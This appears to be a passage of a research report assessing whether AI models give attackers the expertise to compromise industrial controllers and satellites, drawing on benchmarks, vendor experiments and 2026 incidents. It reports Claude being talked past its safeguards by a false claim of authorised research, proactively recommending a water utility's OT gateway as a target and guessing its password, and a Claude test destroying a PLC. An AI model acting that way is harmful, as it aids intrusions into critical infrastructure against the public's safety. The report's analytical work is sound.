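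Over the same period, the models improved a great deal on a second practice network, which imitates a company's offices and has 32 steps. With the same computing budget, the average rose from 1.7 steps to 9.8. This difference is weak evidence that industrial systems resist AI better than offices do. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that when GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos failed on the industrial network, they got stuck on the ordinary computer systems in front of the control system rather than on the control system itself. Their scores therefore measured how well they broke into computers, and provided almost no evidence about whether they could have learned the plant.

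GPT 5.5 was evaluated on both tests. It could not get through the institute's industrial network, but it succeeded in 79% of its PLCBench runs, where Zhou and colleagues gave it access to a PLC. For that model, access was a bigger obstacle than either kind of knowledge.

On 13 May 2026 the institute announced that Claude Mythos had become the first model to complete the industrial network, in about three attempts out of ten, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*. In February, the best model had stopped at the third step. Claude Mythos also completed the office network in six attempts out of ten.

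Results on a chain of steps can jump like this because an attack succeeds only if every step does. Suppose for simplicity that the seven steps are equally hard and independent. Then a 30% chance of completing them all corresponds to about 84% on each step, since 0.84⁷ ≈ 0.3. A model that managed 95% on each step would complete the chain 70% of the time. A modest gain in reliability on each step therefore more than doubles the success rate, so past scores on long chains are a poor guide to what the next model will do.

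#### A whole plant in the laboratory

Booz Allen's October 2026 test comes closest to a complete industrial site. The models met all eight goals and moved a robotic arm. The test took place in an isolated laboratory and began with the edge of the network already compromised (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*).

This is stronger evidence about newer models than PLCBench provides, and it covers more of the route into a plant. But meeting eight objectives out of eight does not show that a model succeeds reliably. GPT 5.5 also reached its goal at least once in all 16 pairings of PLC and process, yet it failed in a fifth of its runs. An attacker at a real plant may get only one good chance, so the success rate per attempt is more useful.

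The goals also differed in kind. An agent that moves an arm succeeds as soon as the arm moves, while the agents in PLCBench had to hold a process in a bad state as a controller kept correcting it. Booz Allen (2026) also has a commercial interest, having launched a product for defending against AI attackers the month before, together with an index of how dangerous 18 models are as hackers.

### The shortage of realistic plants

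Better tests are difficult to build because realistic plants are scarce too. Anthropic worked with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, and said PNNL's expertise and physical equipment let it provide more realistic test environments than an AI company could have obtained. PNNL (2026) used Claude to build an agent called ALOHA, which simulates attacks on critical infrastructure so that defenders can study them. Anthropic said that neither side could have run the experiments alone.

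The same shortage affects attackers, who cannot buy a copy of a particular plant to practise on. A simulation might partly substitute for one if a model could write it accurately from stolen documents, but none of these tests asked a model to do that.

Zhou and colleagues designed PLCBench so that others can swap in new models, controllers and processes. Defenders or researchers could therefore repeat the experiment fairly cheaply with current models, withholding the description of the process, then the readings, then both, to see how far the success rate falls. Adding trained operators, who would notice the disturbance and try to counteract it, would cost a good deal more.

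## Can AI models read undocumented firmware?

The agents in PLCBench learned about their PLCs from outside, by sending messages and reading the replies. The firmware inside a PLC contains everything they were trying to find out and more, including how the device handles each message, any password the vendor built in, and any programming mistake that would let an intruder past a key check. Vendors often post firmware updates on their websites, so the barrier is usually that few people can read the firmware.

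### Why firmware is hard to read

Programmers write source code, in which they might name a number "tank level" and add a comment about what happens when it gets too high. A compiler translates the source code into machine code, the numerical instructions that a processor carries out, and drops the comments. The compiler can keep the names, called symbols, but vendors usually strip them out before they ship a product. Someone who opens the finished firmware can see that the device compares two numbers and jumps to another instruction if the first is larger, but has to work out that one number is the level in a tank and the other an alarm limit.

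Firmware is usually harder to read than desktop software. It may run on a processor that few analysts know, whether in a PLC or a satellite. Sensors and motors appear in the code only as memory addresses, and the manual that explains the addresses may be confidential or lost. Analysts also learn a lot by running a program and watching it, but firmware often won't start without its own hardware.

Having only machine code to work from has never stopped well-funded attackers, though. CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used, and *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi et al., 2026) reports that 46.5% of them are in products from vendors that do not release source code. Many of these products are presumably popular ones, where a single flaw gives access to thousands of victims and easily pays for a specialist. A flaw in a rarely used PLC may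 be just as easy to find, but attackers have had little reason to look for it.

### What reverse engineering involves

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does from its compiled form. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) divides it into stages, based on studies of professional analysts. The analyst first identifies the file type and processor and maps the program's structure. In the comprehension stage, the analyst finds the functions that matter, recognises what they calculate, and states the conditions that an input has to meet. Finally, the analyst builds something to test the conclusion.

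Software has long helped with the mechanical stages of reading firmware. A disassembler turns machine code into readable instructions, and a decompiler turns those into rough source code without the original names. But a person still had to read the output, which can run to thousands of functions. An AI model can do much of that reading, suggest what each function is for, and write the small programs that analysts use to check an idea.

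Comprehension was still the weak point for the models that Benkraouda and colleagues tested. They gave nine models from the Claude and GPT-5 families 88 puzzles from hacking contests that require recovering a hidden piece of text from a program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 62% overall, including 93% of the easier set and 48% of the harder one, though models could recite some answers to the easier set from the puzzle's description alone. On the hard puzzles, the agents typically recovered the program's structure but failed to understand what it did. More money, more time or an instruction not to give up led to success in only 10% to 15% of the failed runs, so the agents seem to have lacked understanding more than effort.

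### Reading large, unfamiliar programs

AI agents can already analyse some small programs within minutes. In *CrackMeBench*, David and Gervais (2026) gave agents five minutes and three guesses to find an input that a small program would accept. GPT-5.5 solved 11 of the 12 main tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven and Kimi K2 solved five. But those programs average only 36 lines of source code, according to Spence and colleagues, while real firmware has thousands.

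Spence and colleagues therefore built a harder test, SRE-Bench. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 programs, averaging about 17,000 lines each, and never published them, so no model could have seen them in training. The researchers compiled these in different ways to make 262 files, each with six tasks. Three of the programs are firmware for a fictional secure microcontroller, with encrypted start-up code, custom cryptography and decoy functions. The agent could reach the device only through an emulator, and the tasks ranged from making contact with the device to taking full control of it.

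| Model | Mean score, all files (out of 6) | Files fully solved | Mean score, firmware (out of 6) | Cost per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.55 | 82% | none graded | $13.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.69 | 31% | 6.00 | $42.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.58 | 27% | 1.67 | $34.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.91 | 13% | 4.67 | $23.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.02 | 4% | 3.17 | $17.80 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.85 | 1% | 1.33 | $0.50 |
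| Grok 4.5 | 0.45 | 1% | 2.00 | $13.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.21 | 0% | 0.83 | $26.60 |

The averages exclude runs that produced no result to grade. GPT-6 Astra often refused on safety grounds, so its averages cover only 181 of its 262 files, and none of those 181 is firmware.

Six of the seven models with a firmware score did better on firmware than on the test as a whole, and GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks. However, these results come from only three programs, each compiled twice. The programs were shorter than the others and lacked the extra protective layers wrapped around half of the other files. Although the chip was fictional, its instruction set was presumably ordinary, since the programs were written in C, C++ and Rust and needed a working compiler. The test is therefore good evidence that a model can learn an unfamiliar device, but weak evidence about how well models handle rare processors.

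Missing symbols matter less than analysts might expect. When symbols were stripped, scores fell by 50% to 71% for the four weakest models and by 10% to 15% for three stronger ones, while GPT-6 Astra's score did not fall. In *REBENCH* (2026), models struggled to recover the original names and data types from stripped programs, but an agent can understand what a function does without knowing its original name.

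Deliberate protection held up better, except against the newest model. Software makers sometimes encrypt a program or scramble its logic to hinder analysts. On otherwise identical files, this cut GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 4.69 to 2.50, and every other model except GPT-6 Astra fell to 0.33 or less. Astra lost 0.10 points, though each point cost it 1.5 times as much. Scrambling still relies on obscurity, because the program has to unscramble itself to run, and it appears to have stopped working within about one generation of models.

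OpenAI and Anthropic, which employ some of the paper's co-authors, ran their own models with the safeguards and spending limits removed. Under those conditions, GPT-6 Astra solved 88% of files on a single attempt and 99% at least once in four attempts, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 82% and 98%. Spence and colleagues point out that the four-attempt rates apply only if someone can tell which answer is right. Their grader could, but an attacker has to check the answers against the real device.

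Models also do much better on code that resembles public code. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 both solved every version of a compression program that differed from a public one by about 200 lines, in about ten minutes and for less than $3. On a large compression program written from scratch, GPT-5.6 Sol needed an hour and a half and about $31, and GPT-5.5 fully solved only three of eight versions. Firmware makers reuse a lot of public code, especially for networking, as *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) notes. A firmware image that no outsider has examined may therefore be largely familiar to a model, with only the vendor's own code obscure.

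### Finding the flaw

An attacker who understands a program still has to find a flaw in it. Booz Allen tested whether AI models can do this in half of its Cyber Weapon Index, published in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). It gave 18 models two pieces of compiled software without the source code. One was a small program with a planted flaw, and the other was a large library in real use with a flaw that nobody had previously reported.

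Booz Allen reported that models of every origin scored near the maximum on the planted flaw, but nine frontier models scored zero on the real one. One of the nine analysed the right component correctly but concluded it was safe. Only Anthropic's strongest models found the real flaw, and only Claude Mythos 5 understood it well enough to exploit it.

The published scores are harder to interpret. Claude Mythos has 74 points for vulnerability research, followed by Grok 4.5 with 43 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 39, but eight of the 18 models have zero. A model that did well on the planted flaw should have scored above zero, so the near-ceiling result may apply only to the stronger models. A single real flaw is also a small sample. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the answer, since it launched a product, Vellox Labs Guile, with the index and sells another, Vellox Reverser, which uses AI agents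 to analyse malware.

A larger academic test gives a very different impression. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to find any flaws they could in 12 core Windows components whose source code Microsoft does not publish. Each agent had a disassembler and a test computer it could crash at will. Across all experiments, the agents found 146 previously unknown flaws that still crashed a version of Windows released nine months later.

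In the main comparison, GPT-6 Sol found 116 flaws at $37 each in model fees, and Claude Opus 5 found 56 at $175 each. The three open-weight models found 13 to 19 each, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at $11 per flaw. About a quarter of the findings were of types that could let an attacker take control or gain extra privileges. The rest would leak data or crash the machine.

Booz Allen measured something like a model's chance of finding a particular flaw, while Kim and colleagues measured something like its chance of finding any flaw at all. These chances can be very different. If a program contains 50 flaws and a model has an independent 5% chance of finding each one, it will probably miss any particular flaw but has a 92% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92). The chance of finding any flaw is closer to the threat, because an attacker usually needs only one, but the chance of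 finding a particular flaw matters more to a vendor that wants to find them all.

Across the whole comparison, the number of functions an agent read had almost no correlation with the number of flaws it found. GLM 5.3, for example, looked at 113 of the 154 functions in which at least one model found a flaw, but it reported flaws in only 13 of them. This matches what Benkraouda and colleagues saw in their puzzles. Models can now get through code easily, and they differ mainly in how well they notice what is wrong with it.

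Windows is a fairly easy target because Microsoft publishes debugging symbols for it. When Kim and colleagues removed the symbols, GPT-6 Sol found 37% fewer flaws, and without the disassembler it found 67% fewer. They ran each of these conditions only once, and the true loss from missing symbols could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 54%. Even if the loss were 54%, a model would still find flaws without symbols, and PLC firmware normally ships without them.

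### When the device is not a virtual machine

GPT-6 Sol ran more than 13,000 experiments on its Windows machines and crashed them 431 times. After each crash, it could start a fresh copy for almost nothing. To do the same with firmware, an attacker must first get it to run on an ordinary computer, which is specialist work.

*ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave five models, acting as agents, only the catalogue number of a known flaw in an internet-connected device, such as a router. The agent had to find the firmware, get it running and trigger the flaw. Each model tried each of 30 flaws three times. Models succeeded on the real firmware in only eight of the 150 pairings of model and flaw (5.3%). In 45.3% of the runs, the agent attacked a simulation of the flaw instead of the firmware, a result that a beginner might easily mistake for success.

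Twelve of the sixteen successful runs avoided the hard part. In six of them, the device happened to use the same type of processor as the test computer, and in another six, the manufacturer offers a version of its software that runs without the device. The other four, all by GLM-5.2, ran firmware that had been tied to its own hardware. GLM-5.2 came last on SRE-Bench but first here, apparently because it was more persistent in finding the firmware files and in trying something else when a step failed. The models that He and colleagues tested were mid-range or older, and none was as strong as GPT-6 Astra, so the success rate is probably out of date.

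Agents also need someone to check their findings. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* tested agents on small but real firmware images, and the agents could not pinpoint flaws correctly unless a person told them what counted as proof. When simply asked for vulnerabilities, they made guesses that were often wrong and hard to confirm.

### Adapting an attack to another PLC

The best-documented attempt on real industrial equipment is Forescout's experiment with Claude, reported in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 1 September 2026). Forescout had a working attack on one PLC and wanted Claude to make it work on a similar model by the same maker. Forescout had the second PLC and its firmware, but no source code and no way to watch the firmware as it ran.

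Claude succeeded, but only with constant help. The researcher steered it away from dead ends, supplied code for it to read and eventually showed it where in the firmware the flaw was. Forescout also had to switch to a stronger model partway through. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes over several days and cost $535.74 in model fees. Nearly all of that time and money went on working out how the second PLC behaved. After that, Claude needed only minutes to produce variations on the attack.

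Forescout concedes that the same researcher could have done the job faster and for less money without AI. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier for a specialist, the researcher's time for the whole session would cost about $850, and the fees bring the total to nearly $1,400. Without AI, the researcher would have cost less than $850. In this case, AI made the attack more expensive for someone who already had the skill, and the attack still required that person.

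The researchers then tried to extend the attack into a tool for controlling the PLC remotely. One of Claude's tests wrote to permanent memory and destroyed the device. Forescout says the researcher working alone would probably have avoided this, though people also ruin equipment when they experiment on it. An attacker practising at home would have to buy another unit, which would cost little unless the PLC was rare.

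The experiment was one attempt on one device, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and then Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced. A newer model would probably need much less steering, judging by SRE-Bench, where GPT-5.5 scored 1.02, GPT-5.6 Sol 3.69 and GPT-6 Astra 5.55. Sonnet 4.6 also pointed to what may be a separate, previously unknown flaw, which the researchers set aside to investigate later.

### What the specialist still adds

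Bruce Schneier and David Lie predicted this division of labour in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026). They argued that models are probably weakest on software unlike what they saw in training, such as industrial control systems and medical devices, but that an attacker who knows one of these fields could use a model to multiply that expertise. The firmware scores on SRE-Bench are evidence against the first claim, at least for ordinary processors. Forescout's experience supports the second, since the researcher knew when Claude was wrong.

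A specialist is still useful for getting firmware to run, checking findings, and testing on a physical device without wrecking it. But the slow work of reading the firmware used to take most of the time, and once a model does that, one specialist can cover many more devices. Attacks therefore become easier first for groups that already employ specialists, and probably later for beginners.

Firmware flaws matter more to owners whose devices have other protections, such as an added key check or safety systems that an attacker cannot change with ordinary commands. Forescout previously told owners that such attacks should probably not be a high priority. It now advises them not to dismiss a flaw just because it looks hard to exploit, but it also sells the monitoring it recommends.

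Buyers can use the same tools. A utility no longer has to rely on the vendor's word about whether a controller has a built-in password, and could pay a specialist with a good model to check before it signs the contract. But the safeguards on public models hinder this work. GPT-6 Astra produced no gradable result on almost a third of the SRE-Bench files, mostly because it refused, even though none of the tasks involved writing an attack.

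## Have real attackers used AI to make up for missing expertise?

At least one attacker has tried. In January 2026, an intruder who showed no real knowledge of industrial systems relied on a language model to find a route towards a Mexican water utility's controls, but the attempt failed. As of late August 2026, no published investigation had traced physical damage at an industrial site to an attacker's use of AI. The attackers who disrupted American plants that year used the controller makers' software, and the agencies that investigated them did not mention AI.

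### The water utility in Monterrey

The intrusion was part of a much larger theft from Mexican public bodies. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026), which summarises Gambit's findings, reports that someone took about 150 gigabytes of data, including 195 million citizen records, between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker, and Live Science's *Hackers used AI* attributes the theft to a small group rather than one person. Gambit counted at least nine affected organisations, while Dragos, in *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, counted 11 besides the water utility. According to SC Media, Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach.

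The utility serves the Monterrey metropolitan area. Dragos examined more than 350 files that Gambit had recovered from the intrusion, mostly AI-written attack scripts. Anthropic's Claude planned the intrusion and built the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen data and wrote it up in Spanish. The main tool was a 17,000-line program with 49 modules, all built on publicly known techniques. Claude revised it whenever a step failed, and Dragos estimates that this cut the time needed to make tools from days or weeks to hours. SC Media reports that Claude flagged some of the requests, but the attacker got past this by claiming to be doing authorised security research.

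In January the attacker got into the utility's office network and told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, software that passes data between control equipment and office systems and lets staff monitor the equipment through a web page. The attacker had not asked about industrial equipment, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. Claude still identified the gateway, rated it a valuable target because of its link to critical infrastructure, and recommended targeting it.

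The gateway's login page required only a password. Claude advised guessing it, read the vendor's documentation for ideas, and ran two rounds of automated guesses. None worked, and the attacker went back to stealing data. Dragos found no sign that the attacker had reached a control system or seen any of the plant's operations.

#### What the model changed

Claude's most important contribution was noticing the gateway. Any thief could have looked up the product's name, but one searching for personal records had little reason to. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, an alert from the water industry's security information centre, argues that AI makes more people capable of targeting operational technology (OT).

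The inequality from the economic case helps explain why the attacker tried and then gave up. The attacker had already done the work of getting into the office network, so one more target took little extra effort, and Claude made learning about it almost effortless. Even a modest prize then justified two rounds of guessing. When these failed, stealing data still offered a better return, which is the kind of choice Florêncio and Herley's argument predicts.

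The password, a weak formal protection, stopped the attack. If the utility had kept a factory-set password, Claude's reading of the documentation might well have been enough to get in. The outcome therefore depended on how exposed the system was, and the model accounted only for the attempt. Without a model, this attacker would probably never have tried, and would almost certainly have done the water supply no harm either.

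The case provides no evidence about process knowledge because the attacker never reached the pumps. A gateway can display the kind of live readings that helped weaker models in the laboratory, so a lucky guess might have given Claude similar readings, but nobody knows what it would have done with them.

These events fit Dragos's view that current models mainly make OT more visible. Dragos, which sells monitoring, also concludes that strategies based only on prevention, such as firewalls and password changes, will become less effective as models improve, so owners need to monitor their industrial networks. That may be true, but this case is poor evidence for it because prevention worked.

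### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

The second case involves many possible targets and much thinner evidence. On 19 August 2026, five US agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy (DOE) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), published advisory AA26-231A, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. It describes unnamed attackers who were using AI to write scripts against a widely used family of PLCs. Some of the agencies' statements are better supported than others.

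| Status | What the agencies state |
|---|---|
| Observed | Attackers look for PLCs exposed to the internet, get into those with default or minimal authentication, and read and write their memory |
| Stated without a basis | A model wrote the scripts, which pose as ordinary monitoring tools |
| Inferred | The attackers are probably studying sites and testing tools in order to cause disruption later |
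| Possible | Halted production, safety incidents and damaged equipment |

The agencies do not explain in the main text of the advisory how they know that a model wrote the scripts. They may have recovered the attackers' files, had help from an AI company, or relied on intelligence they cannot publish. Greig (2026) reported in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* that several agencies referred questions to the White House and the NSA, which did not respond before publication.

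The agencies also state that AI-written scripts dramatically reduce the expertise and time needed to attack industrial systems. This is a general claim, and they do not describe what these particular attackers could do without a model. The scripts use a public software library that already handles the PLCs' protocol, so whoever wrote the library had supplied most of the interface knowledge. A competent programmer could have written the rest by hand in more time. Someone who can't program probably could not have, so for that person the model would have replaced missing skill, mostly in programming.

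Siemens played down the warning. According to TechCentral.ie's *AI-backed campaign targets vulnerable Siemens S7 devices* (2026), the company said the advisory contained no new vulnerabilities and that attackers were using new techniques on misconfigurations it had described in July. Siemens also said it had "not identified increased attack levels". Its own security bulletin refers to a "potential active threat", whereas the agencies had written that the risk was not theoretical.

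Siemens has a commercial reason to reassure its customers, but both accounts could be accurate. A manufacturer presumably learns of many attacks from customers, and an owner may not notice an attacker who only reads from its PLC. Jon Braley, who directs threat intelligence for two industry groups that share security information, told the same reporters that members had not mentioned any specific attacks. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors* also notes that the advisory mentions no high-impact attacks.

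Two security executives drew different lessons from the advisory. Brian Proctor, chief executive of Frenos, told Greig that "the barrier that used to be expertise is now time", because AI helps people turn a published flaw into a working script they could not have written themselves, and do it faster. Benny Czarny, who founded the security company OPSWAT, agreed that AI lowers the barrier, but told Infosecurity Magazine that the real lesson was to stop giving attackers a path to critical systems. Proctor also noted that many owners do not know their PLCs are exposed, because an outside supplier connected them, which supports Czarny's view. On the published evidence, Czarny is right about this campaign, because even with easier access to working scripts, the attackers still depended on PLCs that were exposed or poorly separated from other networks.

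### Attackers who used the makers' own software

Another group of attackers got further into American plants in 2026 with no reported help from AI. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury, 2026) attributes the campaign to a group linked to Iran and traces the disruption back to at least March. The agencies first issued the warning on 7 April and expanded it on 22 July.

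The attackers rented servers abroad, installed the programming software that PLC makers sell to engineers, and connected to misconfigured PLCs over the internet. The PLCs accepted the connection as they would have from a maintenance contractor. The agencies stress that this is not a new vulnerability in the products. IOActive (2026), a security consultancy, notes that "no exploit is required" for this kind of attack, because engineers use the same tools every day.

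This makes most of the interface barrier irrelevant. The manufacturers' software lets an engineer, or an intruder, work without knowing how the messages are laid out, so a language model that had mastered the protocol would have added little. The agencies' list of targets covers PLCs from three manufacturers, so the attackers apparently had little trouble moving from one to the next.

Their next steps took more skill. They copied the project files, which contain a PLC's program and settings, then altered or deleted parts of the program and falsified what operators saw on their screens. Some changes disabled critical shutdown and alarm functions, so a process could have become unsafe without anyone in the control room knowing. At one site, the attackers left the normal program working and added instructions that overrode the ones keeping the process within safe limits. That is hard to do with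 random changes, so somebody probably understood at least part of the program.

In a few cases the campaign disrupted operations and caused financial loss, but the agencies do not report any destroyed machinery. The attackers got in because systems were exposed, which supports Dragos's emphasis on ordinary weaknesses. Their expertise seems to have determined how dangerous they were once inside. That is a reason for concern about AI, because a model might show a less expert attacker which parts of a stolen project file keep the process safe.

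The agencies don't mention AI, but the attackers may still have used it. However, CyberAv3ngers, another group linked to Iran, replaced the programs in at least 75 devices in a campaign that began in November 2023, when AI models were far weaker than they are now. State-backed groups could therefore do a good deal of this work without much help from AI. Some controllers also have a physical switch that blocks remote changes to the program, and an attacker in another country can't turn it, regardless of their expertise or help from AI.

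### Damage so far

In early August 2026 US authorities suspected Iran-linked attackers of hitting water systems in at least 12 states. Operators temporarily lost contact with their monitoring equipment and could not log into their own systems, TechCentral.ie reports. SecurityWeek found no confirmed disruption to the water supply as of 20 August, and it was unclear whether the same attackers were behind either of the other campaigns.

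As of late August 2026, nobody had published a case in which a newcomer used an AI model to damage a particular industrial process. The attacker in Monterrey had no industrial expertise and relied heavily on a model, but did nothing to the plant. The attackers who tampered with safety functions had state backing and were not reported to have used AI.

The record after August is less complete. As of 4 December, Siemens's bulletin listed no government advisory about its PLCs after the one of 19 August, which is only weak evidence that nothing happened. The October attacks on French supermarkets caused damage, but an AI model could have saved the attackers little work beyond the one-off work on the controllers.

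### Why such cases are hard to count

An attack counts as a case of AI replacing expertise only if the attacker lacked some knowledge, a model supplied it, and the result depended on it. Investigators can often see the result and sometimes tell that a model was involved, but they can rarely establish what the attacker knew beforehand.

If an attacker asks an AI model what a pump's set point does and then changes it correctly, the plant's records show only a correct change. The question and answer exist only on the attacker's computer and perhaps on the AI company's servers. In *AI Security 2026* (2026), Sophos, which sells security products, describes AI help as invisible in the monitoring data of many incidents. It could prove AI use in one case because the attackers had left their development tools on a device it could examine. Sophos thinks AI-assisted attacks are probably more common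 than any vendor can show.

Investigators who lack such a find have to infer AI use from style. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, studied a campaign that targeted a Mexican transport organisation, federal ministries and water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. It found numbered scripts, each correcting the one before, and considered them consistent with the use of a language model. That is weak evidence, because people also number their scripts and fix them one at a time. Unit 42 then found much better evidence, a chat interface for language models on a server the attackers used, left open to the internet. In a separate Brazilian campaign, it inferred AI use partly from file names containing words such as "creative" and "careful".

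In Unit 42's Mexican case and in Gambit's, investigators relied on material the attackers had carelessly left behind. Unit 42 describes such carelessness as the most reliable way to track less skilled attackers who adopt AI. Careful attackers rarely leave such material, so the record overrepresents careless ones, possibly by a wide margin.

| | Careless attackers | Careful attackers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
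| Intrusions with AI help | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Share that succeed | 5% | 30% | 17.5% |
| Share where investigators can prove AI use | 20% | 2% | 11% |
| Proven cases | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Expected successes among proven cases | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

In this example the true success rate is 17.5%, but among proven cases it is only about 7% (0.8 ÷ 11), and ten of the eleven known attackers are careless. Anyone who judged AI by the published cases would conclude that it mostly helps amateurs attempt attacks that fail. The real record of 2026 looks rather similar, so it is not very reassuring.

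Reports are also likely to overstate how often AI makes up for missing expertise. Skilled programmers use models to save time, so an AI-written script does not show that its user lacked expertise. Security vendors gain attention from AI stories, and a government agency may mention AI to make an old warning about exposed equipment sound urgent. The campaign that Unit 42 describes could also overlap with the one that Gambit found, so the same people may be counted twice.

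Definitions change the totals as well. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, classes Monterrey as an incident in which AI caused harm, because the attacker stole data. A count of successful AI attacks on water utilities could include it, but a count of attacks on water treatment would not. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* reports that Gambit linked six intrusions in June 2026 and two earlier ones to a suspected ransomware operator who used Claude. The victims included an Australian energy utility, but a victim's industry does not show whether the intruder got near its control equipment.

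AI companies can read the questions that attackers ask their models, which investigators at a plant cannot. Those questions may show how little a user knew, but the company usually can't see whether anything happened at the target. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It chose this subset of its bans because it had enough detail to classify what the users had done.

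Combining the two kinds of record would settle many cases, as the recovered files helped to do for Monterrey. But no AI company would have a record if the attacker ran an open-weight model on a private computer.

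## Does obscurity still protect spacecraft?

Satellite builders long found it reassuring that an attacker, who can buy a PLC and experiment on it at home, cannot retrieve a satellite from orbit to study it. They also kept the documentation private, most outsiders could not afford a ground station, and nobody outside the project could copy the on-board software. Ali Abbasi says in Michely's *Whenever there’s a paradigm shift, there are security issues* (2023), an article from Abbasi's own research institute, that people assumed satellites "weren't accessible and that, therefore, they were secure", a belief he helped to test.

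The belief that obscurity protects spacecraft relies on few attackers having access to them or knowing how they work. Cheaper radio equipment has since made access easier. Standard parts and open software have spread the knowledge, though much more for small satellites than for large ones.

### Three satellites in the laboratory

In 2023 a team from Ruhr University Bochum and CISPA, a German security research centre, published *Space Odyssey*, apparently the first study to show that attackers could take over satellites through flaws in their firmware. The team, led by Johannes Willbold, needed a long period of persuasion and several contracts to get the firmware. Commercial providers in particular rarely wanted to reveal details, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Satellite security lags decades behind the state of the art*. The team eventually found partners at the European Space Agency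 (ESA), several universities and one company.

The team analysed three low-orbit satellites: a one-kilogram university satellite that was already retired, a small ESA satellite on which outsiders could run their own experiments, and a larger university satellite with an on-board computer from Airbus.

Willbold and colleagues assumed, as Shannon had, that attackers know everything about a satellite except its secret keys. They then asked what four kinds of attacker could do: an outsider transmitting from a private ground station or another satellite; a customer sending hostile data through the satellite's service; a customer running programs on board, which some satellites allow; and an operator with limited rights trying to exceed them.

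The team counted 13 weaknesses of six kinds, which the table groups by what went wrong.

| Weakness | What it means |
|---|---|
| Missing check on the sender | The craft obeys correctly formatted commands without proof of who sent them |
| Commands with too much power | Functions meant for debugging or updates can change almost anything, with no second check |
| Misplaced trust on board | The main computer treats messages from an experiment as if the operators had sent them |
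| Unverified message lengths | The software accepts a message's own statement of how long it is and handles the wrong data |
| Memory errors | An oversized input overwrites other data |
| Flaws in shared libraries | Code that many craft reuse brings its errors with it |

Both small satellites had at least one radio that accepted commands from anyone who knew the format. One had an authentication function in its software, but the builders had left it switched off. The larger satellite encrypted its commands without authenticating them, so an outsider could not read a command but might still replay or alter one.

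To check their results for the retired satellite, the team ran its original firmware on the same type of processor in the laboratory, with a loudspeaker in place of an experiment, and made the loudspeaker play a sound. For the ESA craft, they had to write their own emulator because none existed for its processor. They showed full control of both in these set-ups, without touching any satellite in orbit. They could only read the code of the third satellite because they lacked documentation for the hardware around its computer.

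These were ordinary mistakes. Thorsten Holz, a member of the team, told Michely that defences in such systems are "20 years behind" those of ordinary computers. According to Ruhr University Bochum, for example, the satellites did not separate code from data, a standard protection on phones and laptops that makes it harder for an intruder to pass off data as a program. The 20-year figure is an expert's impression, and the comparison is a little harsh because laptops handle hostile web pages all day. A satellite with a sound key check would discard a stranger's message before most of its software processed it, but two of the three craft had an unprotected way in.

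### What developers said

Three satellites are a small sample, so the team also surveyed people who build satellites. Persuading 19 professionals to take part took about four months. Between them they had worked on 132 satellites and answered detailed questions about 17.

| Answer | Satellites or votes |
|---|---|
| Had measures to stop outsiders from commanding the satellite | 9 of 17 |
| Had no such measures | 3 of 17 |
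| Declined to answer or did not know | 5 of 17 |
| Named encryption as a measure | 5 |
| Named an obscure protocol as a measure | 5 |
| Used access control on the satellite | 5 |
| Had commissioned or run penetration tests | 2 |

All five developers who named an obscure protocol also said their satellite was protected, so they counted obscurity as a defence. Such direct evidence that builders relied on obscurity is missing for most industrial protocols. Ruhr University Bochum reports that many respondents assumed nobody could attack a satellite without documentation. One wrote that the team had focused on a functioning system "instead of a secure one".

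The survey by Willbold and colleagues shows that unprotected satellites were common enough to find easily, but it doesn't establish their conclusion that most small satellites outside the big constellations have no protection against hostile commands. Of the 12 satellites whose developers gave a clear answer, seven apparently had no encryption, but some of those may have authenticated commands without encrypting them, which is enough to stop forged commands. Even if the 17 satellites surveyed were a random sample, the true share with some protection could be anywhere from 28% to 77%. The sample was not random, because the team approached people it could reach, all of them in Europe.

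#### Secrecy kept researchers away

The paper attributes the lack of outside scrutiny to obscurity, as critics of secret ciphers do. Developers seldom shared their firmware and researchers could not extract it from orbit, so for decades almost nobody outside the industry studied it. The team searched ten years of leading security conferences and found no mention of the main international family of space protocols, whose development began in 1995. TETRA went unstudied for a similar reason.

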